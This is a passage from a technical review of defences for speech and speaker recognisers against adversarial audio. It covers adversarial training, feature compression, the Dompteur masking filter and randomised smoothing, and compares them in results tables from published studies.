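Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst change that fits the perturbation budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, and the average covers all training recordings x and their correct answers y. A problem of this form is a minimax problem. Training alternates between its two parts:

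1. Inner step: keep the weights fixed and search for the change δ that raises the loss most for each recording in a small batch.
2. Outer step: keep the changed recordings fixed and adjust the weights so that the model gives the original answers. Developers usually mix in unchanged recordings.

The next batch needs a fresh search, because the weights have moved and the worst changes have moved with them.

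No one can solve the inner step exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it with an attack. The fast gradient sign method needs the least computation, because it takes a single gradient step that moves every audio sample up or down by the full budget ε. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and usually finds more harmful changes.

Each of those steps needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so with ten steps, training on a batch of attacked recordings takes about eleven passes instead of one. Each pass takes a lot of computation for speech, since ten seconds of audio contain 160,000 samples and the gradient has to reach all of them. In a recurrent network such as DeepSpeech, the gradient also has to go back through every moment of the recording.

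Lan and colleagues add that the training protects only one model, so protecting another system means training it again from the start. They also say that someone has to label every attacked recording by hand, but this seems mistaken, because an altered recording keeps the label of the original.

### Early training with single-step attacks

Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on adversarial examples made with the single-step method. They moved each speech feature up or down by a fixed amount instead of changing the waveform. On Aurora-4, a collection of read newspaper sentences with added noise and different microphones, the average WER fell from 11.05% to 9.49%. The largest gain was on noisy speech from a different microphone, where WER fell from 18.11% to 14.75%. On clean speech, WER rose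 from 3.21% to 3.51%.

In a second experiment, a network trained on clean speech guided the training of another on noisy speech, and the second network had a WER of 9.70%. Adding single-step adversarial examples lowered this to 8.50%. Random changes of the same size lowered it only to 9.48%, which shows that the direction of the changes mattered.

But Sun and colleagues wanted a recogniser that coped better with ordinary noise, and they never attacked the finished model. A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), lists their work among defences and credits it with a 23% reduction in word error rate. That figure is the fall from 11.05% to 8.50%, which includes the benefit of the second network and doesn't measure resistance to attacks. The survey also warns that adversarial training may not work against unknown attacks.

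### Protection against familiar attacks

Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, did attack their trained models. They studied speaker identification, in which a system picks the speaker from a fixed list, here 251 people from LibriSpeech. They set ε to 0.002, which kept the changes about 30 decibels quieter than the speech. Without a defence, the network correctly identified the speaker in 94% of clean recordings, 25% after a single-step attack, and none after 100 steps of projected gradient descent.

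Training on single-step attacks failed. Accuracy stayed at zero under the 100-step attack, dropped slightly to 20% under the single-step attack, and fell to 82% on clean recordings. One large step only roughly approximates the worst change, so training never included the more harmful changes that a longer search finds. Training on white noise didn't help either.

Training on ten-step attacks, the longest that Jati and colleagues could use in training, worked much better. Accuracy was 92% on clean recordings, 73% after the single-step attack, 48% after ten steps, 45% after twenty and 43% after 100. Because accuracy fell only slightly after ten steps, the model had learned to withstand longer attacks than the ones it was trained on.

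The protection was weaker against attacks that differed from those in training. Accuracy fell as Jati and colleagues raised the attack's budget above 0.002. It was only 9% against an attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimises the total energy of the change, with no separate limit on each sample. The inner step did not search for changes of this kind, so the outer step did not train the model to resist them.

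The 9% figure probably overstates the failure. An attack with no fixed limit on how much it changes the audio can keep increasing the change until it succeeds, so the size of the change it needs is a better measure than its success rate. In a later experiment on a similar network, adversarial training left accuracy at zero against the same type of attack but forced the attacker to make the change 19 decibels louder.

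A follow-up from the same group, *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020), acknowledged that researchers had not yet tested such defences against a large and varied set of attacks.

### Twenty-two transformations against seven attacks

In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared 22 ways of transforming the input: seven simple operations (such as rounding, smoothing and filtering), seven forms of audio compression, and eight versions of a new method that compresses features.

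Four of the seven attacks were white-box: the single-step method, projected gradient descent and two versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The other three were black-box. FAKEBOB estimates the gradient from the system's outputs for many slightly different recordings, and SirenAttack moves a population of candidate recordings towards the most successful ones. Kenansville uses signal processing instead of gradients, breaking speech into components and leaving some out. All seven attacks were untargeted, so any wrong name counted as a success.

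The first tests used a conventional speaker model with ten enrolled people, which identified 99.8% of clean recordings correctly. In the easier test, where attackers did not know about the defence, adding random noise worked best. It kept accuracy between 76% and 81% under projected gradient descent, but lowered accuracy on clean recordings to 89.2%. Rounding kept accuracy under attack between 55% and 67%. Averaging neighbouring samples, removing high frequencies, and compressing with MP3 or AAC at a variable bit rate all left it at zero.

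Chen and colleagues then gave attackers full knowledge of each defence. White-box attackers used the crude surrogate gradient against rounding and compression, and averaged over many random draws against the randomised defences. Black-box attackers sent their queries through the defence.

Filtering and smoothing became less effective against white-box attacks because the gradient passes through them. Rounding became less effective against both white-box and black-box attacks. Variable-rate compression also failed against informed white-box attackers. The energy-minimising version of Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy with variable-rate AAC by 70 percentage points, with its change to the audio only about 4 decibels louder.

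Constant-rate compression, which includes Opus, Speex and AMR, appeared to resist attacks better. The informed white-box attacks either did no more damage than the uninformed ones or needed much louder changes to the audio. With constant-rate MP3 and AAC, the energy-minimising attack needed changes 18 to 20 decibels louder than against an undefended system.

This is weak evidence of robustness. Chen and colleagues found that the crude surrogate, which treats compression as leaving the audio unchanged, is too inaccurate to work for constant-rate compression, and they called for a better one. WaveGuard's linear predictive coding had also looked secure until its developers attacked it with a proper gradient. Uninformed attackers using projected gradient descent had already reduced accuracy with the constant-rate codecs to at most 23%, which left little accuracy for a better attack to remove.

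White-box attackers overcame both randomised methods, added noise and feature compression, by averaging over enough random draws. Both methods still resisted FAKEBOB and SirenAttack, which compare the system's outputs for similar recordings, because randomness can hide the small differences these attacks rely on. Feature compression also remained partly effective against Kenansville, but added noise did not. Chen and colleagues expected other black-box attacks, which had already succeeded against randomised image defences, to do better.

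### How feature compression works

Chen and colleagues call their method Feature Compression, or FeCo. It acts after the system has turned the recording into frames, each described by a short list of numbers:

1. Take the N frames of the recording and choose a ratio, for example 0.2. The compressed version will have K = 0.2 × N frames, rounded up.
2. Pick K frames at random as starting centres.
3. Assign every frame to its nearest centre, move each centre to the average of its group, and repeat until the groups settle. This is the standard k-means method.
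4. Replace each group with its average and pass only these K averages to the speaker model.

A compression ratio of 0.2 reduces a recording of 1,000 frames to 200. Averaging similar frames can cancel adversarial changes that point in different directions. The random start produces different groups each time, so the attacker can't know which frames the system will average together. Chen and colleagues designed an attack that repeats frames so that compression restores the attacker's features, but it worked less well than an attack that averages over random draws. The frame-repeating attack could recover the right frames but not their order.

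FeCo suits speaker recognition because the qualities that identify a voice persist throughout a recording. Speech recognition depends on the order of sounds, which plain k-means can lose by merging frames from opposite ends of a sentence. Chen and colleagues also tried a version that preserves the order of the frames, but tested it only on speaker recognition. FeCo therefore generalises across attacks, but probably not to other tasks such as speech recognition.

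### Combining training with a transformation

On its own, FeCo kept accuracy at only 13% to 21% under projected gradient descent, even when the attacker did not account for it. Chen and colleagues then built it into a neural network and trained the two together. They switched to a network like the one Jati and colleagues used, again with 251 speakers, because their first model could not be trained adversarially.

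Training used ten-step attacks averaged over ten random draws, so generating the attacks took about 100 gradient calculations per batch. The table gives the accuracy of the trained systems. All the attackers knew about the defence.

| System | Clean | Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.06% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training alone | 95.67% | 53.83% | 85.63% | 0.03% |
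| With rounding | 95.74% | 64.08% | 79.84% | 0.31% |
| With added noise | 95.57% | 59.22% | 94.69% | 39.80% |
| With averaging of samples | 93.59% | 43.12% | 83.55% | 0.03% |
| With median smoothing | 92.76% | 44.13% | 76.38% | 0.17% |
| With downsampling | 95.32% | 44.06% | 79.91% | 0.69% |
| With FeCo | 97.81% | 85.50% | 98.08% | 39.94% |

Averaging, median smoothing and downsampling all made adversarial training worse. They remove some of the information that distinguishes speakers, and an informed attacker can compute gradients through them. Rounding helped against projected gradient descent but hurt against FAKEBOB, and it let the energy-minimising attack succeed with a change about 10 decibels quieter. When Chen and colleagues added frequency filters before training, the trained network identified only about 2% of clean test recordings.

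They attribute FeCo's success to its randomness. The network trains on a different version of each recording every time, which has the effect of a larger and more varied training set. This would also explain why FeCo improved accuracy on clean recordings compared with adversarial training alone. Added noise is also random but provides less variety. Averaging over more draws stopped helping an attacker after about 50 draws with added noise, compared with about 275 with FeCo.

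The 85.50% accuracy in the table was measured against an attack that used 50 draws. When Chen and colleagues used 275 draws and smaller steps on a sample of 1,000 recordings, accuracy fell to 60.62%. The same changes lowered accuracy with adversarial training alone to 47.0%, so FeCo's advantage was 13.6 percentage points, less than half the advantage in the table.

The stronger attack needed 27,500 gradient calculations per recording (275 draws at each of 100 steps), compared with 100 against adversarial training alone. This would slow down someone attacking thousands of recordings, but it is a small obstacle for someone who has a copy of the model and needs only one recording to work.

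Carlini and Wagner's attack could also defeat the combination almost every time if its change to the audio was only 15.6 decibels quieter than the speech. At that level, the perceived-quality score fell to 1.40 on a scale with a maximum of 4.5, so a listener would probably notice the change.

These results are stronger than those for any single transformation, but they come from the defence's own designers. They also concern identification, while voice login uses verification. Chen and colleagues expected similar results for verification but did not test it.

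### The argument that training does not suit audio

Abdullah and colleagues had rejected adversarial training for two reasons, but they did not train a model to test either one. They said it would reduce accuracy on genuine speech, which would put off users of voice assistants. They also said it might not work against attacks based on signal processing, because feature extraction can produce similar features from attacked and genuine recordings. Training on both would then confuse the model without teaching it to tell them apart.

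The results for Kenansville support the second prediction. Adversarial training alone left accuracy at 0.03%, the same as without a defence. Chen and colleagues also tried training on Kenansville's recordings, but this didn't help and made the system much worse on genuine speech. They offer a different explanation: these recordings are heavily distorted yet fool the model only by a small margin, so they make poor training material. The 40% accuracy with added noise or FeCo may not show real resistance, because random answers disrupt the search Kenansville uses to decide how much of the speech to remove.

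The first prediction was also right. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean recordings by only 3.4 percentage points, but the error rate more than quadrupled, from 0.94% to 4.33%. FeCo reduced the error rate to 2.19%.

The two papers disagree mainly because they judged the defence by different attacks and tasks. Adversarial training works fairly well for choosing among 251 speakers when the attacker makes small, gradient-based changes. Abdullah and colleagues were considering consumer products and relied on their finding that such attacks did not transfer between speech recognisers.

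In speaker recognition, adversarial attacks do transfer between models. Jati and colleagues computed changes to the audio using one network and tested them on another with a different design. A 100-step attack computed on the larger network lowered the smaller one's accuracy from 98% to 8%, and an attack in the other direction lowered the larger one's accuracy from 87% to 36%. Defending speaker recognition against gradient-based attacks is therefore worthwhile even when the model is secret.

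### Adversarially trained Whisper models

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) extends the comparison to speech recognition, testing four variants of adversarial training on the small version of Whisper. The table gives WER on English speech, with the range across the four trained models in the last column.

| Attack | Without training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.70–5.86% |
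| Projected gradient descent | 61.06% | 8.13–9.80% |
| A waveform attack designed to transfer | 78.84% | 30.29–39.14% |
| The burst that silences Whisper | 99.52% | 5.94–6.11% |
| Changes to speech features | 75.43% | 67.23–71.26% |

Adversarial training increased errors on clean speech by about a fifth, and it brought the word error rate under projected gradient descent close to the clean level. The loss of accuracy on genuine speech therefore doesn't rule out adversarial training for recognisers. But the attackers computed every change against the ordinary Whisper model, not the trained ones, so the attack results in the second and third rows probably make the defence look better than it would under an adaptive attack.

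The attack on speech features from the WaveGuard discussion had the same handicap and still caused errors in about two-thirds of the words. The attack generates new audio, so its waveform can differ from the original by more than the training budget at any sample, even if the words still sound the same to a person. The models had learned to resist small changes to samples, but not every change that listeners would ignore.

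Randomness alone did not solve this problem either. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) randomly vary the numerical precision of a recogniser's calculations and report better robustness, including against adaptive attacks. In the Whisper experiment, a voting version of this defence had a word error rate of 45.62% under projected gradient descent and 78.60% under the feature attack, slightly worse than no defence.

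### Training only against likely attacks

A company that adapts a public recogniser to its own data usually keeps the adapted model secret, but attackers can still download the original. Abdullah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that adversarial recordings might transfer from the original to the adapted model, because adapting a model may leave its decision boundaries largely unchanged.

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for four large recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, adapted to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Untargeted changes computed on the public models, at least 27 decibels quieter than the speech, raised the adapted models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Models remained vulnerable even after adaptation with up to 1,000 hours of speech.

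Standard adversarial training helped, but WER remained too high for practical use. Nafez and colleagues argue that it asks too much of a recogniser that may choose each token from more than 50,000 options. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ

where ∇L(x) is the gradient, with one value for each audio sample. If δ may change each sample by at most ε, the worst change raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Standard training therefore tries to make the model less sensitive at every sample at once.

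An attacker who has only the public model will choose the change that is worst for that model. If this change is εu, where u is its direction, the private model's loss L rises by about ε∇L(x) · u, and training only has to keep this quantity small. Nafez and colleagues do this by computing the training attacks on the public model, which stays fixed, instead of on the model they are training.

The full method, TransferBreaker, adds a penalty when the private model's internal representation of an attacked recording moves away from the public model's representation of the clean one. It also trains on changes computed from both models' gradients. With TransferBreaker, average WER under attacks from the public model was 27.8%.

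The second addition was needed because the narrower training gave only limited protection against an adaptive attacker, who can apply the same training method to the public model, using different speech data, and then attack the resulting copy. Changes computed on the copy still transferred to the private model. Training on gradients from both models made these attacks much less effective but lost some protection against the simpler attacks from the public model. The penalty on internal representations recovered only part of that loss.

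## Removing sounds people cannot hear: the Dompteur recogniser

Adversarial training is meant to make a model give the right answer on attacked recordings. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) have the more modest goal of making every successful attack loud enough for people to hear. They accept that someone with full control of a recording can always fool a recogniser, if only by replacing the recording with a spoken command.

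Dompteur (French for "tamer") is a speech recogniser that discards sounds people cannot hear, so that attackers cannot hide changes among them. It does not flag attacked recordings or guarantee a correct transcript, so it fits neither of the two categories in the 2023 survey.

### How one sound hides another

People hear a sound only if it is stronger than a threshold, which is higher for very low and very high frequencies. Other sounds raise this threshold, an effect known as masking. In frequency masking, a loud tone at, for example, 1,000 hertz makes quieter tones at nearby frequencies inaudible. In temporal masking, a loud sound hides quieter sounds of the same frequency very briefly before it starts and for up to a few hundred milliseconds after it ends, while the ear recovers. MP3 encoders use a model of masking to decide which details to discard.

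An attacker can use the same model to decide where to change a recording. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) calculated the hearing thresholds for each recording and restricted the gradient search wherever a change was close to becoming audible. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser. In a listening test, 22 people transcribed the original recordings with a word error rate of 12.59% and the attacked ones with 12.61%, and none of them made out the hidden commands. But when listeners compared the two versions directly, they usually rated the original higher.

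One of the attacks in the WaveGuard tests also hides its changes this way. It comes from *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). The technique was still in use in 2025, when *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* applied it to systems that clean up noisy speech.

In 2018, Schönherr and colleagues predicted that training a recogniser on MP3 audio would only move its weakness into the audible range, which they saw as a drawback. Three of them later worked on Dompteur, which was designed to have this effect.

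### Filtering and retraining

Dompteur processes every recording before its neural network receives it:

1. Split the recording into short frames and measure S(n,k), the strength of frequency k in frame n.
2. Use a masking model to calculate H(n,k), the strength a sound needs at that frequency and moment for people to hear it.
3. Set the component to zero if S(n,k) ≤ H(n,k) + Φ, and otherwise leave it unchanged.
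4. Discard all frequencies below 200 or above 7,000 hertz.

The margin Φ, in decibels, controls how much the filter removes. At Φ = 0, the filter removes only sounds that the model predicts people cannot hear. At positive Φ, it also removes faint sounds that people can hear.

The frequency limits work on the same principle. The human voice lies mostly between 300 and 5,000 hertz, while a recording with 16,000 samples a second contains frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried many limits and chose the pair that gave the lowest WER on clean speech.

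They retrained the recogniser because one trained on ordinary recordings relies partly on inaudible detail. Filtering the input raised the original Kaldi's WER from 5.90% to 8.74%. A version trained on filtered speech had a WER of 6.10%, or 6.33% with the masking filter turned off. Retraining therefore recovers most of the accuracy lost to filtering. WaveGuard's mel and LPC transformations also discard detail that listeners hardly need, but they work without retraining because WaveGuard only compares transcripts.

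However, the filter still lets through some changes that people cannot hear, because it compares each component's total strength with the threshold, not the strength of the attacker's change. Where the speech is loud, the component passes, and so does an inaudible change to it.

Eisenhofer and colleagues ran the 2018 hiding attack against Dompteur, and it never succeeded. But that attack put its changes in sounds the filter removes. They report no attack that both takes the filter into account and hides its changes in the sounds the filter keeps.

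### How much louder the attacks became

The recogniser was Kaldi, trained on about 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. For the adaptive attack, Eisenhofer and colleagues picked 50 recordings of about five seconds each and tried to make Dompteur transcribe each one as "send secret financial report". The attackers knew everything about the system and could change the recordings as much as they liked.

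The last column of the table gives the strength of the speech relative to the change, averaged over successful attacks. A lower number means a louder change, and a negative number means the change was stronger than the speech.

| System | Successful attacks | Speech relative to change |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without hiding | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with hiding | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
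| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 of 50 | 0.85 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | -4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | -7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | -15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's main claim is that Dompteur made attacks 24.33 decibels louder. This is the difference in loudness between the hidden attack on Kaldi and the attack on Dompteur at Φ = 12, where the average comes from two recordings. At Φ = 0, where the filter follows human hearing, every attack succeeded, and their changes to the audio were only about 5 decibels louder than the hidden attack's.

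Most of the protection therefore comes from removing faint sounds that people can hear, which makes the recogniser less sensitive than a human listener and also less accurate. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a Φ of at least 12 against strong attackers, which raises the WER on clean speech by at least 1.82 percentage points, or roughly a third. At Φ = 14, the WER was 7.83%.

The frequency limits added little protection. In a separate test without the masking filter, attackers facing narrower bands moved their changes into the remaining frequencies, and the changes were about equally loud for all six bands. Attacks did fail more often with the narrowest bands. With a band of 300 to 3,000 hertz, 11 of 20 attacks succeeded, compared with 18 of 20 for 300 to 7,000 hertz.

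An attack may still exist at Φ = 14 despite the zero. Since the attackers had no limit on the change, their failures may point to a weak attack, as failures did with the temporal dependency test. The search treated the filter's choice of components as fixed, so the gradient did not account for the fact that strengthening a removed component would bring it back.

The attack's success also depended heavily on its search settings. At Φ = 9, 4 attacks succeeded with the smallest of four step sizes and 23 with the largest. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that new attack strategies might do better.

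They also tested only targeted attacks, and say that untargeted ones are fairly easy. The table therefore doesn't show how loud a change must be if the attacker only wants to ruin the transcript.

Dompteur avoids one of the problems the 2023 survey identified. Its filter is fixed signal processing, so it gives attackers no second neural network to fool, and its designers needed no examples of attacks to build it. But attackers can compute gradients through the filter, as in the adaptive attack, and the recogniser behind it is still a neural network with the usual weaknesses.

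### Hearing a noise and recognising an attack

To check that people notice the louder changes, Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 listeners online and played them speech, music and birdsong. For each recording, the listeners scored the sound quality of six versions from 0 to 100: the original, a deliberately degraded copy, a hidden attack on Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12. The researchers chose recordings on which the attack at Φ = 12 was cleanest, which made the test harder for the defence.

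Which version people heard explained 76.5% of the variation in their scores. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that attacks on Dompteur are clearly noticeable. But this percentage covers all six versions, including the original and the spoilt copy, which listeners should find easy to tell apart, so it does not directly measure how much more noticeable Dompteur made the attacks.

The listeners also had the original for comparison, which a victim would not have, as Schönherr and colleagues noted about their own test. They judged sound quality and were not asked whether they would suspect an attack.

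Other studies suggest that people can hear an attack without recognising it. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people listened to each of six attacked recordings. They then learned that each contained a hidden voice and tried to pick the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the recordings, only one or two people chose correctly, compared with about three expected from guessing.

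*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports a similar result for attacks played through a loudspeaker. Listeners classed 13.16% of them as normal audio, 71.58% as noisy and 15.26% as containing background speech. Even on a second hearing, they recognised only 3.68% of the commands.

These attacks did not have to get past Dompteur, and the changes that succeeded against it at Φ = 12 would be much harder to overlook. But a loud noise is not necessarily suspicious. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that how plausible a sound is depends on the setting, because white noise can occur naturally, while a perfectly clean song is an odd thing to send to a voice application.

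Music playing near a smart speaker, however, is ordinary. At Φ = 0, attacks hidden in music were 3 decibels quieter, relative to the music, than unhidden attacks on the original Kaldi. At Φ = 12, only 3 of 50 succeeded, with changes about 2 decibels quieter than the music. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that music's large swings in loudness make these figures look better for the attacker, and that the recordings sounded as distorted as the attacked speech.

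Making an attack audible gives no protection when nobody is listening. A voice assistant may pick up a command in an empty room, and a transcription service may process thousands of files that no one ever plays. Even someone who hears the noise may not react before the system has carried out the command. Eisenhofer and colleagues would ultimately like attacks to work only if a listener can understand the hidden command, and describe Dompteur as a first step towards this. An intelligible command would be a much better warning than noise, but someone would still have to be there to hear it.

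### Masking in newer recognisers

Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, applied the same idea to a Conformer, a more modern type of recogniser. They trained a small 13-million-parameter model from scratch on 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Their masking filter sets inaudible components to zero, as Dompteur does at Φ = 0. They compared this filter with a mel spectrogram, the input that Whisper uses; a plain spectrogram, which keeps every frequency separate; and an option that imitates how the ear's response to one frequency weakens when neighbouring frequencies are present.

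The third column shows how many percentage points ordinary noise and distortion added to the WER. The last column shows how strong the speech was relative to the change made by Qin and colleagues' hiding attack.

| Input to the recogniser | WER, clean speech | Added WER, ordinary noise | Speech relative to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 5.25% | 23.73 | 21.3 dB |
| Plain spectrogram | 4.66% | 21.93 | 15.0 dB |
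| Spectrogram with masking | 5.71% | 26.75 | 10.8 dB |
| Weakening by neighbouring frequencies | 5.27% | 21.03 | 8.6 dB |

Masking forced the attacker to make changes about 10 decibels louder than with a mel spectrogram, but only about 4 decibels louder than with a plain one. The 4-decibel gain is close to the modest gain from Dompteur at Φ = 0. Even this may be an overestimate, because Shah and Raj used only ten recordings and suspect that the masking filter's abrupt cut-off made gradients less useful to the attacker.

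Against untargeted attacks, masking did better than the mel spectrogram but worse than the plain spectrogram. It also made the recogniser more vulnerable to ordinary noise, an effect that the *Dompteur* paper did not measure. The fourth option did better than masking in every column.

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of Dompteur's full method on a large pretrained recogniser, though one may exist. In the closest test, Wong and Shen (*Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, 2025) put a simple low-pass filter in front of one of the smallest Whisper models without retraining it. They attacked it with the kind of short burst of sound that stops Whisper from transcribing. The filter weakened the attack most when it removed frequencies above a cutoff of 6,500 to 7,000 hertz, which is close to Dompteur's upper limit.

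Wong and Shen did not compute a new burst for the filtered system, so the test was non-adaptive. The attackers in the Dompteur experiments had adjusted to narrower frequency bands without making their changes louder, so a new burst might well work. Removing masked sounds would probably help even less. The burst comes before the speech, when little other sound can hide it, so it is likely to be audible and Dompteur's filter would let it through.

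Retraining is another obstacle. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained Kaldi from scratch on 81 hours of speech, while the largest versions of wav2vec 2.0 used tens of thousands of hours for pretraining alone. They suggested that adapting an existing model might reduce the training needed, but did not try it.

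## Adding noise and voting: randomised smoothing and its guarantees

The evidence for Dompteur, adversarial training and the detectors that compare transcripts comes from attacks that failed, and a better attack might succeed. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical proof instead. The system makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. The defender can then calculate a size below which no change to the recording can alter that answer, however the attacker found the change.

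Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the type of guarantee that speech researchers now use in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They worked on images, but the proof holds for any input that is a list of numbers.

### How a vote becomes a guarantee

Take a model f that sorts recordings into a fixed set of classes, such as a list of speakers. Smoothing builds a new classifier g from it:

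g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest

Here η is the noise, one random value for each audio sample, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives class A for a share p_A of the noisy copies and gives no other class for more than a share p_B. Then g(x + δ) is still A for every change δ whose Euclidean norm is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

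The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the samples, so it measures the change across the whole waveform. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. R is the certified radius.

The proof works because the noisy copies of the original and altered recordings overlap heavily when δ is small compared with σ. With two classes, even the model most favourable to the attacker gives A for a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the altered recording's noisy copies, where ‖δ‖ is the norm of the change and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If p_A is 0.9, a change of 0.5σ cannot lower that share below 78%. A can lose the vote only when the change reaches 1.28σ, which can lower the share to 50%.

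This argument holds however f works and however the attacker searches. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A and p_B alone are not enough to certify a larger radius.

The guarantee has limits even inside the radius:

- It covers the stability of the answer, not its correctness. If f misidentifies most of the noisy copies, g gives the same wrong name throughout the radius.
- It applies to g, so the original model f remains as easy to attack as before.
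- It holds only with high probability, because the defender has to estimate p_A from a limited number of runs.

The last limit makes certification slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100 runs to pick the likely class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A, accepting a 0.1% risk of overstating the radius. At that risk, the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ with 10,000 runs or 3.8σ with 100,000, even if every run gives the same answer.

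Returning an answer without a certificate takes far fewer runs. With 100 runs per image, the smoothed classifier declined to answer for 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the system refuse to answer by choosing a change just inside the radius that brings the vote close to a tie.

The defender does not need the original recording. If the system certifies a radius around the recording it receives, any original within that radius would have produced the same answer.

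### A worked example

Let σ = 0.01, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, with samples on the scale from -1 to 1:

R = 0.005 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.0128

One second of speech contains 16,000 samples. A change at the certified radius, an L2 norm of 0.0128, alters each sample by 0.0128/√16,000, or about 0.0001, if it is spread evenly. An attack that can alter each sample by up to ε = 0.001 can have a norm of 0.126, about ten times the certified radius.

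Attacks of that size already cause many transcription errors. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) measured a WER of 10.9% on clean speech for DeepSpeech 2, a later version of DeepSpeech. At ε = 0.001, a single-step attack raised it to 34.6% and a seven-step attack to 46.4%.

With the same vote shares, certifying ε = 0.001 for one second of speech would take ten times as much noise, σ = 0.1. Żelasko and colleagues tested that noise level on DeepSpeech 2 and on a Transformer, a more modern design, and the WER of both rose to at least 70% because the noise masked the speech as well as the attack.

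Even in the original example, the noise is about 100 times as strong as the change it guards against, and the ratio gets worse for longer recordings. A ten-second recording with the same votes has the same certified radius, but the change per sample shrinks to 0.00003.

### Voting on sentences

A transcript can be any sequence of words, so noisy copies of a recording rarely produce exactly the same one. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts. A majority vote then does no better than picking one transcript at random.

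Their solution was to vote on words, with a method called ROVER that the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine different recognisers. ROVER lines up the transcripts, using the time at which each word occurs, and keeps the most common word in each position. Suppose three noisy copies give:

- "open a front door"
- "open the fond door"
- "open the front floor"

The vote gives "open the front door", although no single copy was right.

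Olivier and Raj usually voted over 16 copies, since ROVER becomes impractically slow above about 50. They tested two ways of helping the recogniser cope with the noise. One was to train it for one more pass through the training data with noise added. The other was speech enhancement, which uses a conventional filter to estimate and reduce the noise and requires no retraining.

On clean LibriSpeech recordings, DeepSpeech 2 had a WER of 9.7% without a defence. Noise with σ = 0.01 raised it to 27%, and a majority vote over 100 copies did not change it. Word voting over 16 copies lowered it to 20%, and adding the extra training lowered it to 9%, slightly better than the undefended system. At σ = 0.02, training and voting gave 12%. Enhancement and voting did worse, with 14% at σ = 0.01 and 26% at σ = 0.02. For a Transformer, enhancement and voting raised the WER from 5.7% to 8.1% at σ = 0.01 and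 15% at σ = 0.02.

### Results under adaptive attack

Olivier and Raj attacked 100 recordings with full knowledge of the defence, averaging the gradient over 16 random draws. The table's middle columns give the WER of DeepSpeech 2 under an untargeted attack that kept the change at least 35, 30, 25 or 20 decibels quieter than the speech. The last column shows how many decibels quieter than the speech the change was when Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack succeeded, so a lower number means a louder change.

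| Defence | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 71% | 79% | 100% | 16 dB |
| Training on noise only, σ = 0.01 | 12% | 50% | 64% | 82% | 100% | 19 dB |
| Training and noise, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 30% | 46% | 57% | 82% | 14 dB |
| Training, noise and voting, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% | 14 dB |
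| Training, noise and voting, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 8 dB |
| Enhancement, noise and voting, σ = 0.01 | 20% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 70% | 10 dB |
| Enhancement, noise and voting, σ = 0.02 | 36% | 40% | 46% | 56% | 71% | 5 dB |

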